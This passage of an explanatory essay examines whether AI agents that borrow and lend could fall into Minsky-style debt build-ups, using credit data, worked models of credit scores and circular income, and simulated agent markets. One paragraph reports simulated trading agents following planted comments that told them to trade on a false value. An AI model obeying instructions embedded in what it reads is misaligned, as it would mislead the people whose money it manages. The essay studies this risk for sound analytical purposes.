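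Agent Credit allows a longer version with real money. One use ustack.app suggests is an agent that regularly borrows USDC to buy ether. Aave's loans have no due date, so the agent could hold the ether for years without renewing the loan, as long as the collateral kept enough of its value. If the human's collateral is also ether, a fall in its price would reduce the value of both the agent's investment and the security for its debt.

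## Whether calm periods lead AI agents to lend and borrow more

An agent that borrows to buy something that will outlast the loan depends on lenders to renew the loan. Minsky's theory also requires lenders to become more generous after a run of repaid debts. The historical evidence that human lenders do this is fairly good, with some gaps. There is very little evidence about AI agents, so the argument depends on which parts of an agent economy could learn from a calm period at all.

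### Calm and credit before banking crises

Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, collected yearly figures on bank lending in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008. They found that growth in lending over the previous five years, after inflation, helped to predict financial crises. When loan growth was one standard deviation faster (about 7 percentage points a year), the risk of a crisis was about 2.8 percentage points higher, a large increase on the average risk of just under 4 per cent a year. Most of the predictive power came from loan growth two years before the crisis.

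The forecasts' score is the chance that they gave a random crisis year a higher predicted risk than a random quiet year. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The forecasts scored 0.717, or 0.646 when they covered the years after 1983 using only earlier data. Fast credit growth is therefore a useful but unreliable warning sign.

These results connect debt with crises but don't show that calm caused the debt. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) comes closer to testing whether it did, with data covering 60 countries, up to 211 years and 259 banking crises. To measure calm, the paper compares how much monthly share returns varied within a year with a slow-moving trend built only from past data.

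Danielsson and colleagues found that the level of volatility did not predict crises after they controlled for inflation, public debt and other conditions, but unusually low volatility did. When volatility averaged 1 percentage point further below its trend over five years, the probability of a crisis was about 1 percentage point higher. The effect was weaker over one year (0.64 points) and over ten (0.84 points). They suggest that people need a few years of calm to change their expectations, and that after long enough people stop finding the calm unusual.

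Debt also rose after calm periods. In 37 countries since the 1960s, each point of unusually low volatility was followed by a rise of about 0.73 points in excess credit (credit above its trend relative to GDP). Financial firms' leverage (assets divided by their own capital) rose too. On Schularick and Taylor's sample, low volatility alone scored 0.80 as a predictor of crises, and adding credit growth raised the score to 0.85.

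This is probably the best statistical support for Minsky's claim about calm, but the link does not appear in every sample. Danielsson and colleagues found none for 1800 to 1913, when stock markets mattered less. They also found none in 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006 with either of two lists of crises, and they attribute this to the small number of crises in that sample. They controlled for interest rates when they studied credit, but something else could still have caused both quiet markets and easy lending.

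### How good news can raise debt

In *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis*, Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues (2015) derive the drift towards debt from rational learning rather than euphoria. Banks and their creditors in the model don't know how likely good times are, so they update their estimate after each period.

*Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and the Leverage Cycle* (Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, works through a numerical example. The true chance of a good period is either 89.8 per cent or 28.6 per cent, and it never changes. Everyone starts out 87.9 per cent sure that the higher figure is right, so they put the chance of a good period at 82 per cent. Banks can fund safer projects, which return 1.37 per unit invested in a good period and 0.78 in a bad one. They can also fund riskier projects,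 which return 1.89 in a good period and 0.19 in a bad one.

1. At the start, banks fund only the safer projects.
2. A good period follows. By Bayes' rule, everyone is now about 96 per cent sure of the higher figure, and the estimated chance of another good period rises to 0.87.
3. That is enough to make the riskier projects attractive, and banks put 65 per cent of their portfolios into them. Creditors can see this. But they also think a bad period is less likely, so they cut the interest rate from about 10 per cent to about 9. Banks increase their borrowing by 177 per cent.
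4. If a bad period comes next, banks default on 64 per cent of what they owe. If the earlier period had also been bad, they would have borrowed less, kept to safer projects and defaulted on only 24 per cent.

The expected default rate falls from 9.1 to 8.2 per cent after the good news, even though the loss in a bad period is now far larger. The creditors are reasoning correctly about probability. Borrowing jumps so much partly because banks have only two kinds of project to choose from, and the new estimate happens to be high enough to make them switch to the riskier kind.

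In this model, lenders' beliefs eventually settle on the truth, so the beliefs of a lender with a long record that includes bad times should drift much less. But a market for loans to AI agents would start with almost no record.

Other models reach a similar result through prices. In *Financial Instability via Adaptive Learning* (Williams, 2015), calm markets lead investors to expect higher returns and less volatility. They buy more shares, which pushes up prices and makes the returns look even better. Once they have invested much of their wealth, a small shock can cause a large fall in prices. *Minsky financial instability, interscale feedback, percolation and Marshall-Walras disequilibrium* (Solomon and Golo, 2014) describes the build-up as feedback between the size of individual loans and the interest rate that all firms face.

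### The paradox of debt

Borrowing to invest also raises profits. If profits grow as fast as debts during a boom, firms need not become more indebted relative to their income. González and Pérez-Caldentey (2018) write that this "paradox of debt" challenges the foundation of Minsky's hypothesis. Critics argue that Minsky wrongly generalized from a single firm, whose debts rise when it borrows to invest, to all firms together.

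Suppose a country's firms owe 500 and make profits of 100 a year, a debt-to-profit ratio of 5. This year they borrow another 20 to buy machines from one another, and profits rise to 120. *The Missing Macro Link* examines how the change in this ratio depends on whether firms distribute their profits. If the machine makers use the extra 20 to repay debt, total debt stays at 500 and the ratio falls to about 4.2. If they pay it to owners who save it, debt rises to 520, but the ratio still falls, to about 4.3.

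That second case looks worse over time. If firms keep borrowing 20 a year and paying out the proceeds, profits stay at 120 while debt grows. After five years they owe 600 and the ratio is back at 5. If they then stop borrowing, profits return to 100 and the ratio rises to 6.

The paradox shows that debt ratios don't inevitably rise, which is a serious objection to treating Minsky's drift as a law, but it doesn't show that the drift is rare. In Schularick and Taylor's data, growth in loans relative to GDP predicted crises slightly better than growth in loans alone, with a score of 0.743 against 0.717. This suggests that debt tended to outgrow income before crises, although the data include loans to households as well as firms.

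Firms can also become more fragile without owing more. *The problem of increasing fragility in the "financial instability hypothesis"* accepts that Minsky's argument does not hold in general, but it distinguishes two sources of fragility. High debt exposes a firm to falling profits, while debt that is too short-term for the investment it funds exposes the firm to rising interest rates. An agent that replaced a monthly loan with a daily one of the same size would become more fragile in the second way, even though its debt ratio would stay the same.

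### Where the learning could happen

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed until someone updates the model. A model that lent cautiously in January should therefore lend about as cautiously in June if it is given the same information. A calm period can affect its decisions only by changing the information it receives or the rules it operates under.

Total lending could still rise, because money can move towards the more generous lenders. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) models investors whose beliefs about repayment never change. The optimists lend more, so they gain more when borrowers repay and have a larger share of the money next time. The paper is about people, but its assumption of unchanging beliefs fits a lending agent with fixed weights fairly well.

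Suppose one agent always lends 80 per cent of its funds and another always lends 20 per cent. Each starts with 100, and loans earn 5 per cent a week. At first they lend a total of 100, half of their combined funds. After 20 weeks without a default, the first agent has 219 and the second has 122. Together they now lend about 200, or 59 per cent of their funds, although neither has changed its policy. The share rises this way only if operators leave the profits with the agents that earned them.

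Optimistic investors gain during a calm period, but they may not over a longer history that includes some defaults. Datta and Sethi ran a version in which the true chance of a good outcome was 80 per cent. When investors cared only about average returns, most of the wealth eventually went to people who were too pessimistic, with an average belief of 71 per cent, because accurate investors lent too much and lost wealth in bad periods. When investors were strongly risk-averse, the average belief was 88 per cent, which was too optimistic.

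Calm periods could also affect lending through an agent's memory. A lender that keeps notes might read a record of 100 repayments before it decides on the next loan, and a reset would remove that influence unless the ledger supplied the history again. The nearest evidence suggests that such notes have a weak effect on how generous current models are. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated Nepalese town and compared runs with and without memory. Removing memory made no detectable difference to any outcome, while replacing the underlying model changed all of them. But they had few matched runs and measured outcomes such as wealth and spending, so this is only indirect evidence about lending.

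Credit scores seem a more likely source of drift. They are stored outside the agent, so they survive its resets, and existing designs already raise credit limits based on repayment records, as the test-network lender Credex does. Operators could also become less cautious. After a quiet year, an operator using Airre and Lijour's budget formula might lower its estimate of the cost of exposure, which would raise the agent's budget even though the agent's own judgement had not changed.

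Retraining could change lending more abruptly. If a developer retrained a lending model on a year in which nearly everyone repaid, the new version might predict repayment more often than the old one did. Every lender using the model could then loosen its terms on the day of the update.

### A credit score that improves until the borrower defaults

A simple scoring rule can by itself make lending rise during calm periods. Suppose a lender represents its uncertainty about a borrower's default rate with a Beta(1,19) distribution. This is equivalent to having seen one default in 20 periods, so the lender estimates the rate at 5 per cent. It accepts an expected loss of 1 per period and assumes it would lose the whole loan in a default, so it lends 1 / 0.05 = 20.

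After n periods without a default, the belief becomes Beta(1,19 + n) and the estimated default rate is

1 / (20 + n).

The limit after n clean periods is 20 + n. After 100 clean periods, the estimate has fallen to 0.83 per cent and the lender offers 120, six times as much as at the start. The limit rises even if the lender has no mood or opinion about the economy.

How fast a lender extends more credit during calm periods depends heavily on the strength of its starting belief, which the designer of the score chooses. A lender that started with Beta(10,190) would have the same initial estimate of 5 per cent, but after 100 clean periods its estimate would be 3.3 per cent and it would lend 30.

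The lender that lends 120 has good reason to think this borrower is safer than average. If the borrower had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting in each period, independently of everything else, it would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of a clean record after 100 periods.

More accurate estimates of each borrower's risk can increase lenders' losses when borrowers default together. Suppose 1,000 borrowers never default in ordinary periods, but each period has a 1 per cent chance of a downturn in which they all do. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 periods pass without a downturn. If they do, lenders estimate each borrower's risk at 0.83 per cent, much closer to the true 1 per cent than their original estimate of 5 per cent. But a downturn in the next period would then cost lenders 120,000 in total, six times the 20,000 it would have cost at the start.

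Vercelli (2009), in *Minsky Moments, Russell Chickens, and Gray Swans*, adapts a remark of Bertrand Russell's about chickens. The chickens on a farm trust the farmer because he feeds them every morning, but one day he sends them to slaughter. A lender's record can likewise be accurate about every period so far and contain no information about a coming crisis.

A rising credit limit can keep a bad borrower's repayment record clean. Suppose an agent earns 10 a period and pays 5 per cent interest a period on its debt. It always borrows up to its limit and spends the money on things that bring in no income. The lender renews the principal each time and asks only for the interest.

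The agent easily pays interest of 1 on a debt of 20 and 6 on a debt of 120. After 181 clean periods it owes 201, and the interest of 10.05 exceeds its income, which makes it a Ponzi borrower in Minsky's terms. It still pays on time because each on-time payment raises its credit limit by 1, and it can use the new loan to cover the gap. It defaults after 201 clean periods, when it owes 221 and the interest of 11.05 exceeds its income plus the new loan. Its estimated default rate is then 0.45 per cent, the lowest yet. The agent's income never fell, and nothing went wrong elsewhere in the economy.

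Rules about market risk can loosen in the same mechanical way. Danielsson and colleagues cite earlier research on banks, which found that a fixed risk limit allows larger positions when measured volatility falls. Suppose an operator lets an agent hold a token as long as a price fall of two daily standard deviations would lose no more than 10. If the standard deviation is 5 per cent, the agent can hold 100 worth of the token. If the standard deviation drops to 2.5 per cent in a calmer market, the agent can hold 200 under the same rule.

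### Income that comes from other borrowers

Lenders could fix this by checking the borrower's income as well as its repayment record. This would have stopped the agent above long before it owed 221. The check works less well if agents earn their income from one another.

Suppose ten agents each earn 10 a week, after costs, from outside customers. A lender lets each agent owe up to ten weeks' income, or 100. It charges the 8 per cent weekly interest of the earlier examples and sets no date for repaying the principal. Each agent then starts borrowing 10 a week to buy reports from the next agent in a circle. The reports cost almost nothing to produce, so each agent's weekly income rises to 20 and its limit rises to 200. Operators withdraw whatever is left after interest.

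| Week | Debt of each agent | Weekly income | Limit | Weekly interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 8 |
| 20 | 200 | 20 | 200 | 16 |
| 21 | 200 | 10 | 100 | 16 |

In week 20 the agents reach their new limits and have to stop buying reports, so each loses the income that its neighbour's borrowing had provided. In week 21 each of the ten owes 16 in interest and earns 10, although it has paid every bill on time and kept every outside customer. A lender looking at any one of them in week 10 would have seen income twice as high as before and debt at half the permitted level.

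The paradox of debt applies here too. Whether the circle is harmless depends on what happens to the money after the sale. If operators left the extra 10 in the agents' accounts and the agents repaid the lender with it, their debts would never build up.

It also depends on how much of the borrowed money reaches other borrowers. If agents spent nine-tenths of it on outside suppliers, each would earn only 1 more a week, and the limit would rise to 110. That is probably closer to how agents spend money today. But the two coffee roasters that sold each other overpriced coffee on 90-day terms created a crude version of the circle to meet a revenue target. A lender that raised limits in line with revenue would give agents a similar reason to trade this way.

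A lender could protect itself by counting only the borrower's income from customers who are not borrowing to pay. This is difficult with human firms because a bank rarely knows how its borrower's customers got their money. A shared ledger of payments and loans among agents could make it much easier, if it includes all of the agents' debts.

### What simulated agent economies show

A direct test would be to run an economy of AI agents for a long time and measure whether debt grows faster than income while nothing goes wrong. Two fairly long simulations come close, but neither tests the full drift toward heavier debt.

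Regmi and colleagues built a simulated town with 762 businesses and 100 agents that work shifts, buy food, set prices and pay one another. The simulation accounts for every rupee. The agents were reluctant to spend. When 20 of them received a grant of 5,000 rupees each, they still held 96.7 per cent of the money 311 simulated hours later. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3 to 4 per cent of the windfall, compared with 20 to 50 per cent for human households. When the researchers increased the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level, but wages barely moved.

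Agents that leave their money unspent do not resemble Minsky's eager borrowers. If they are also reluctant to borrow, a calm period might raise their credit limits without raising their debts much, and the scoring example above would overstate the danger because it assumes that the agent always borrows the maximum. But an agent that hoards a gift might still take a loan to finance a profitable job. The result may also be specific to the model and to the few things for sale in the town.

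The length of the simulation also mattered, because agents' wealth rankings changed slowly. Their correlation with the starting rankings was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks, and 0.752 after 26 weeks in the single run that lasted that long. A researcher who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that the distribution of wealth hardly changed, and could just as easily miss a slow rise in debt.

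*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has more of the features that Minsky's theory depends on. It simulates 180 months of a city in which language models run households, firms, a government and a central bank. Households can save, borrow or invest, and firms can borrow from the central bank to buy equipment. The simulation reproduces several familiar economic patterns, such as higher inflation when unemployment is low.

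Feng and colleagues do not check debt relative to income. The loan rate is the central bank's policy rate plus a fixed mark-up, so a long run of repayments does not make loans cheaper for a borrower. The central bank raises the policy rate by formula when inflation or output is high, which would tend to restrain a boom. Even if debts grew in this city, it would be hard to attribute the growth to lenders who had learned from a calm period.

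A better experiment would reproduce the comparison that Bhattacharya and colleagues make in theory. Researchers could give lending agents discretion over limits and interest rates, run some economies through a long calm and others through an early downturn, and then apply the same shock to all of them. If Minsky is right about agents, the calm economies should have higher debt relative to income and larger losses. Repeating the runs with fixed limits, or with lenders that cannot see borrowers' repayment history, would show whether the scores, the agents' judgement or something else was responsible.

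### Limits that tighten in good times

The standard remedy is to tighten lending rules as debt builds up and relax them after a downturn. In 2010, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed a "countercyclical capital buffer". Banks would have to hold extra capital when credit had grown unusually fast relative to GDP, and could draw on it when conditions worsened.

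A version for the lender with the Beta(1,19) belief could shrink the expected loss it accepts as lending grows. Suppose all its borrowers have equally clean records, and it sets the accepted loss at 20 / L, where L is the current loan to each of them. After n clean periods the loan must satisfy

L = (20 / L) × (20 + n), so L = √(20 × (20 + n)).

This gives 20 at the start, as before, but 49 instead of 120 after 100 clean periods. The lender still rewards a good record, but a downturn that hit everyone after those 100 periods would cost about two and a half times as much as one at the start, compared with six times as much under the original rule.

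Limiting the amount of debt may not be enough to reduce default. In the 2011 version, when Bhattacharya and colleagues capped banks' borrowing in good times, total borrowing fell but default did not. The banks moved money from safer projects into riskier ones to make up for the smaller loans. Harsher penalties for default reduced the losses when bad times followed good, but made banks default on a larger percentage of their debt in every other bad outcome. A limit on riskier investments minus safer ones, as a share of total borrowing, did reduce default and left people better off overall.

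An agent could get around a simple cap in the same way. If it may borrow only 50, it can still switch from spending the 50 on data for a job that a customer has already ordered to spending it on a volatile token. Lenders that supply computing time or data directly, as George suggested, would prevent this, at least for the loan itself.

Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that market measures of risk failed to give warning before the 2008 crisis because they reflected the same optimism as the loans. They prefer to track quantities, such as how much banks have moved into riskier projects. This advice suits agents well, since the borrower in the scoring example had its best score on the day it defaulted, although its debt had been visibly rising for 200 periods.

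It is less clear who would enforce such a limit. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that banks competing on returns move into riskier projects after fewer good periods, so a lender that tightened alone would probably lose business to one that did not. In a single lending pool, the rule can be coded to apply to every loan. Separate pools would need access to one another's loan records. If three pools each applied the square-root rule without that access, an agent with 100 clean periods at each could borrow 49 from each and owe 147, more than the original lender would have allowed without tightening.

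## Why many agents may take on debt at the same time

An agent that borrows from three pools at once may ruin itself and cost those pools money. A wider debt crisis happens only if something pushes many agents into debt at the same time.

Common exposure means that one cause affects many agents directly. If a price feed reports a token at twice its true value, 50 agents may all borrow too much against it, even if none of them has dealt with another. Contagion means that one agent's loss causes another's, for example when a bankrupt agent leaves its suppliers unpaid. A limit on what agents may owe one another would slow contagion, but it would do nothing about a faulty price feed.

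Common exposure can affect the build-up, when many agents borrow, as well as the later shortfall, when many can't pay.

| Shared input | How it could raise many debts | How it could cause many defaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | an update makes every copy readier to borrow | every copy misjudges the same kind of job |
| Prompt or menu | the wording favours borrowing | an ambiguous instruction leads agents to skip payments |
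| Price feed | a high price raises every limit that depends on collateral | a false low price sets off sales of sound collateral |
| Credit score | a quiet year raises every borrower's limit | a new formula cuts every limit on the same day |
| News | a report of strong demand leads agents to buy stock on credit | a report of weak demand drives away their customers |

Only some of these causes, such as rising credit scores and retraining on a quiet year, depend on calm. A badly designed menu or a false price can push agents into debt at any time, and could lead to a debt crisis that calm did not cause.

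### How correlation changes the risk

Suppose n agents each have a loss with variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' losses is ρ. The variance of the average loss is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

As the number of agents grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/n shrinks towards zero because the agents' separate misfortunes average out, but ρσ² stays the same.

Suppose 100 agents each have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, so that σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. On average, five default. If the defaults are independent, the standard deviation of the share that defaults is about 2.2 per cent. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 9.9 per cent. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation drops to 0.2 per cent if defaults are independent, but only to 9.7 per cent if they are correlated.

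Even a correlation of 0.2 between agents' defaults could come from a fault that occurs in one period out of 20 and makes 47 per cent of agents default. In the other 19 periods, about 3 per cent would default. A lender that has 100 agents as borrowers and can survive 15 defaults would fail about once every 20 periods with this fault, but almost never if its borrowers defaulted independently.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated this kind of correlation for trading decisions. The researchers gave seven language models 64 scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5.

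Such agreement can be useful. In a simulated market where the agents had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then showed every agent eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also instructed agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the error may reflect obedience rather than poor judgement.

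### A menu that changed a market's debt

Li (2026), in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, tested a common cause that should not matter at all: the order in which a menu lists the same three actions. Each simulated market had 15 borrowers, five for each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). They started with tokens worth 100 USDC each and with debts secured on those tokens. In each of 15 rounds, a borrower could choose to:

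- lever up, which meant borrowing USDC to buy up to five more tokens and adding them to its collateral;
- delever, which meant selling tokens to repay debt;
- hold, which meant doing nothing.

Li ran 12 pairs of markets, matched on starting debts, instructions and schedule. In one market of each pair, all 15 borrowers saw the menu options in the same order. In the other, Li spread the six possible orders across the borrowers. Li randomly assigned orders to the 12 same-order markets so that "lever up", "delever" and "hold" each came first in four.

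Li measured debt growth in units of initial unused borrowing capacity, which is how much more a market's borrowers could have borrowed at the start. One unit averaged about 4,660 USDC. Debt grew by 0.61 units more in markets with "lever up" first than in their partner markets, and by 0.51 units less in markets with "delever" first than in theirs, a difference of 1.12 units. Of the 8,100 equally likely ways to assign the first actions, only the actual one and its mirror image gave a difference this large.

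Some of the 1.12 comes from the partner markets, because those paired with "delever" happened to borrow more. Comparing only the shared-menu markets gives a gap of 0.83 units, or 3,767 USDC per market. Markets whose menu listed "lever up" first finished with an average debt of 11,435 USDC, 58 per cent more than the 7,218 USDC in those that listed "delever" first. When Li replaced the models with fixed rules that ignored the menu, the order made no difference.

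Debt grew by about the same amount on average in the shared-menu markets (0.706 units) and the mixed ones (0.712), but the standard deviation was about twice as large with shared menus (0.47 versus 0.23). This is consistent with the variance formula, since the effects of a shared menu add up across borrowers instead of cancelling.

The market's collateral rule limited new borrowing but never forced anyone to sell. A borrower could take a new loan only if its total debt afterwards was at most 70 per cent of the value of its collateral. Borrowers sold about 30 tokens per market when "delever" came first and about 9 when "lever up" did, and the cap did not affect that choice. Li replayed the recorded requests with and without the market's rules, and found that the rules removed 59 per cent of the difference in borrowing but only 7 per cent of the difference in repayment.

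The cap also valued collateral at the market's own token price, which rises when borrowers buy. A borrower with 10 tokens can owe up to 700 when the price is 100. If other borrowers' purchases push the price up to 105, the limit rises to 735, although the tokens would still sell for only 1,000 elsewhere. In the markets with "lever up" first, 16 borrowers ended up owing more than 70 per cent of their collateral's outside value. None did in a replay that used the outside price. Using the market's own price added only about 0.14 units to the gap in debt, and it probably matters less for large lending protocols such as Aave, which take prices from outside sources.

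No borrower in these markets went through a forced sale, and no lender lost money. To estimate what the extra debt could cost, Li calculated the losses if the token's price then fell by 30 per cent and stayed there. Lenders would write off 630 USDC per market with "lever up" first and 151 with "delever" first.

The gap in losses is much wider than the gap in debt because a lender loses nothing until the debt passes a threshold, and more borrowing pushes more loans past it. A borrower's 10 tokens would be worth 700 after the fall. Whoever liquidates a loan receives collateral worth 8 per cent more than the debt they repay, so the 700 covers only 700 / 1.08, or 648, of debt. A lender owed 690 therefore loses 42, while one owed 600 loses nothing.

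This is strong evidence that a trivial shared input can change actual balances in a simulation. It is weaker evidence about lending outside a simulation, because these loans carried no interest and the borrowers had little else to do.

### Which models borrowed

Each of the three models ran a third of Li's borrowers, but Llama accounted for 86 per cent of the tokens bought on credit and made every sale. Qwen made 1,800 decisions and never chose to trade. Mistral asked to borrow only when instructed to look for opportunities, and the cap blocked more than half of those requests outright. Llama had made 77 per cent of the requests, measured in tokens, before the cap was applied, so the cap made borrowing more concentrated.

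The prompt's wording seems to explain part of this. In an earlier version, which also listed the actions in the answer format, Qwen sometimes asked to borrow. After Li removed that list and added a sentence saying that not trading was always a valid choice, the order of the menu no longer affected Qwen's responses. The experiment does not show why Llama traded so much more than the others under the same prompt.

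The two models that traded also responded differently to the order of the menu. Llama chose "lever up", a request to borrow, in about 40 per cent of its decisions regardless of the option's position. But it chose "delever", a request to sell, in 22.5 per cent of decisions when that option came first and 6.8 per cent when it came last. Mistral chose "lever up" in 24 per cent of decisions when it came first and only 1 per cent otherwise.

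Li also tested three larger models: Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a set of fixed situations without news, none of them traded under the revised menu. Li then placed them in the simulated market and added news in four of the 15 rounds, with each item moving the token's price by about 5 per cent. The order of a shared menu again affected debt, but by 0.33 units (p = 0.02), compared with 1.33 for the small models with the same news. Llama accounted for 0.26 of the 0.33 and Gemini for almost none. The order had no clear effect on scenario write-offs.

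Sensitivity to menus may therefore be mostly a problem of small or older models, although operators might well choose such models for cheap routine work. The larger models responded much more strongly to news. They asked to trade in 49 to 85 per cent of their decisions in news rounds, depending on the model, but only twice in 3,960 decisions in the other rounds. Even models that barely respond to a menu can start trading at the same time because they read the same news.

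### Agents that don't copy one another

Regulators often call the danger herding, in which investors ignore their own information and follow the crowd. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025).

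Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found less herding among language models than among people. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro through an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal of the asset's value that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

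In one version, the best choice is always to follow the signal, buying on good signals and selling on bad ones. The models did this in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent. In another version, the price adjusts slowly and following the crowd can be profitable. There the models followed their signals 97 per cent of the time and the professionals 51 per cent. In the first version, the models made the same trade regardless of their signal in 9 per cent of decisions, trading against the crowd when they did, and the professionals did so in 19 per cent. In the second, the models never did this and the professionals did in 12 per cent of decisions.

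The models often ignored what they could have learned from other traders' trades. In one session, after four sales had helped push the price down to 15.52, an agent with a bad signal bought. It reasoned that a 30 per cent chance of the asset being worth 100 made it worth 30. It treated its signal as the only evidence, although the sales were further evidence that the asset was worth nothing.

Hansen and Lee changed this behaviour by telling the models when following the crowd would be profitable. The models then followed the crowd in 47 per cent of decisions in the version where doing so can be profitable. An operator that wants its agents to make money might well give similar guidance.

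Hansen and Lee also varied the colours of the signals. The results barely changed when green meant good news and red meant bad. When they swapped the colours, a quarter of all decisions became errors, with a model buying on bad news or selling on good news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all of these errors and got every decision wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave much the same answers as before.

The agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not need to copy one another to make the same mistake. A thousand lenders using that model could have misread the same colour-coded credit report on the same day. This reliance of many decision makers on one algorithm is usually called algorithmic monoculture, and Hansen and Lee explicitly leave it to other research. The experiment also gave each trader its own signal, whereas agents that buy their data from one supplier would all get the same signal. The more faithfully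 they followed it, the more alike their decisions would be.

### A loss that more agents cannot dilute

Lee later took up this problem with another Federal Reserve economist. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that a shared model creates a risk that persists however many agents use it. They write the loss of agent k as

Lₖ = aₖMB + ξₖ.

Here B is 1 if a shared shock occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock and aₖ is the agent's exposure to it, which averages 1 across agents. The agent's own loss, ξₖ, has mean μ and is independent of the shock and of other agents' losses.

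To measure the danger, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst periods, for example the worst 5 per cent. With very many agents, their own losses average out to μ. If p is no more than 5 per cent, expected shortfall then approaches

Mp / 0.05 + μ.

In their illustration, M is 1, p is 3 per cent and μ is 0.15. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5 per cent of periods, so expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The average loss over all periods is 0.18. Without the shock, both would be 0.15.

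The proof is sound, but it assumes that a shared shock exists. Nagaraj and Lee do not measure how often a flaw in a model affects all its users or how much that costs, and they describe their numbers as illustrative. Li's menus and the swapped colours suggest that such shocks are possible but don't show that a 3 per cent chance is realistic.

In another simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a lone agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses in 99 per cent of cases. In a pool of 256 independent agents, each needs $153. If the 256 agents share a base model, each needs $782, which is five times as much as in the independent pool but still about two-thirds less than a lone agent needs.

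Nagaraj and Lee also argue that when harm is irreversible, only preventing it or exposing fewer agents can lower the shared part of the risk. In their example, every agent is exposed. Each has a 50 per cent chance of causing a harm of size 1 during the shock and a 1 per cent chance otherwise, which gives an expected shortfall of about 0.30. Preventing half of the extra harm, or halving the share of exposed agents, reduces the shortfall to about 0.16. Monitoring leaves it at about 0.30, because they assume monitoring works only after the harm has happened.

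That assumption fits a blockchain payment that nobody can reverse. A spending limit in the loan contract would count as prevention, but an alert after the money has left would come too late. The assumption fits a long build-up of debt less well, because a lender that spots a fault in week 3 can stop lending before week 20.

### Whether mixing models helps

Running agents on a variety of models should help if different models make different mistakes. Suppose the correlation between defaults is 0.4 for two agents on the same model and 0.1 for two agents on different models. Each agent again has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, and there are very many agents. If they all use one model, the standard deviation of the share that defaults is 13.8 per cent. Dividing them equally among four models reduces it to 9.1 per cent. Adding more models could not bring it below 6.9 per cent, because defaults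 by agents on different models are still correlated.

The correlation between models could be higher than in this example. Ross and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs of models from the same company and pairs from different companies, but more capable models behaved more alike. If operators all choose the strongest models, their agents might therefore behave more alike, even when the models come from different companies. The evidence is thin, because the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

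The borrowers in a market can also be less varied than its agents. Li's markets had three equally common models, but one made 86 per cent of the credit purchases and another made the rest. By a standard measure of concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), this equals about 1.3 equally active models. A regulator who counted installed models would find three, and so would underestimate the risk of many agents borrowing at the same time.

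Running agents on different models does little if they all borrow for some other shared reason. Agents on ten different models will all borrow too much if they rely on the same inflated collateral price. They could use several price sources, but this helps only if the sources don't all copy the same exchange.

The order of menu options is much easier to fix. Spreading the six possible orders across borrowers was associated with half as much variation in debt between Li's markets, and an interface provider could do the same with little effort. The changes to the prompt also weakened the effect of order. In a test with fixed situations, listing "lever up" first rather than last raised requests to borrow by 29 percentage points under the old interface and 15 under the new one. But mixing the orders would not have stopped debt from building up, since it grew in all 24 markets.

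Nagaraj and Lee describe another way variety among agents could fail to limit losses. Suppose agents share no model, but each partly follows what the others do, so its loss includes a fraction λ of their average loss. The average loss is then μ / (1 − λ), where μ is the average loss if agents didn't follow one another. If μ is 10 and λ is 0.2, the average loss is 12.5. If agents rely on one another more under stress and λ rises to 0.6, the average loss doubles to 25, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it.

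Nobody has yet tested whether λ rises under stress. The models that Hansen and Lee studied responded little to one another in ordinary conditions, which suggests that λ starts low. Nagaraj and Lee propose repeating that experiment with tighter deadlines, conflicting signals or a larger penalty for being wrong alone.

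## How one agent's missed payment causes others

A loss can spread from one agent to another through debts even if the agents use different models and ignore each other's decisions. An agent that doesn't receive a payment may be unable to make its own, and its creditors may then miss payments too.

Suppose agent A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes D 100, all due today. B and C each hold 20 in cash. A has no cash and expects 100 from a client, but the client pays only 30. A pays that 30 to B. B now has 50 and pays it to C. C now has 70 and pays it to D. All three have defaulted, although B and C would have paid in full if A had.

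### Working out who pays what

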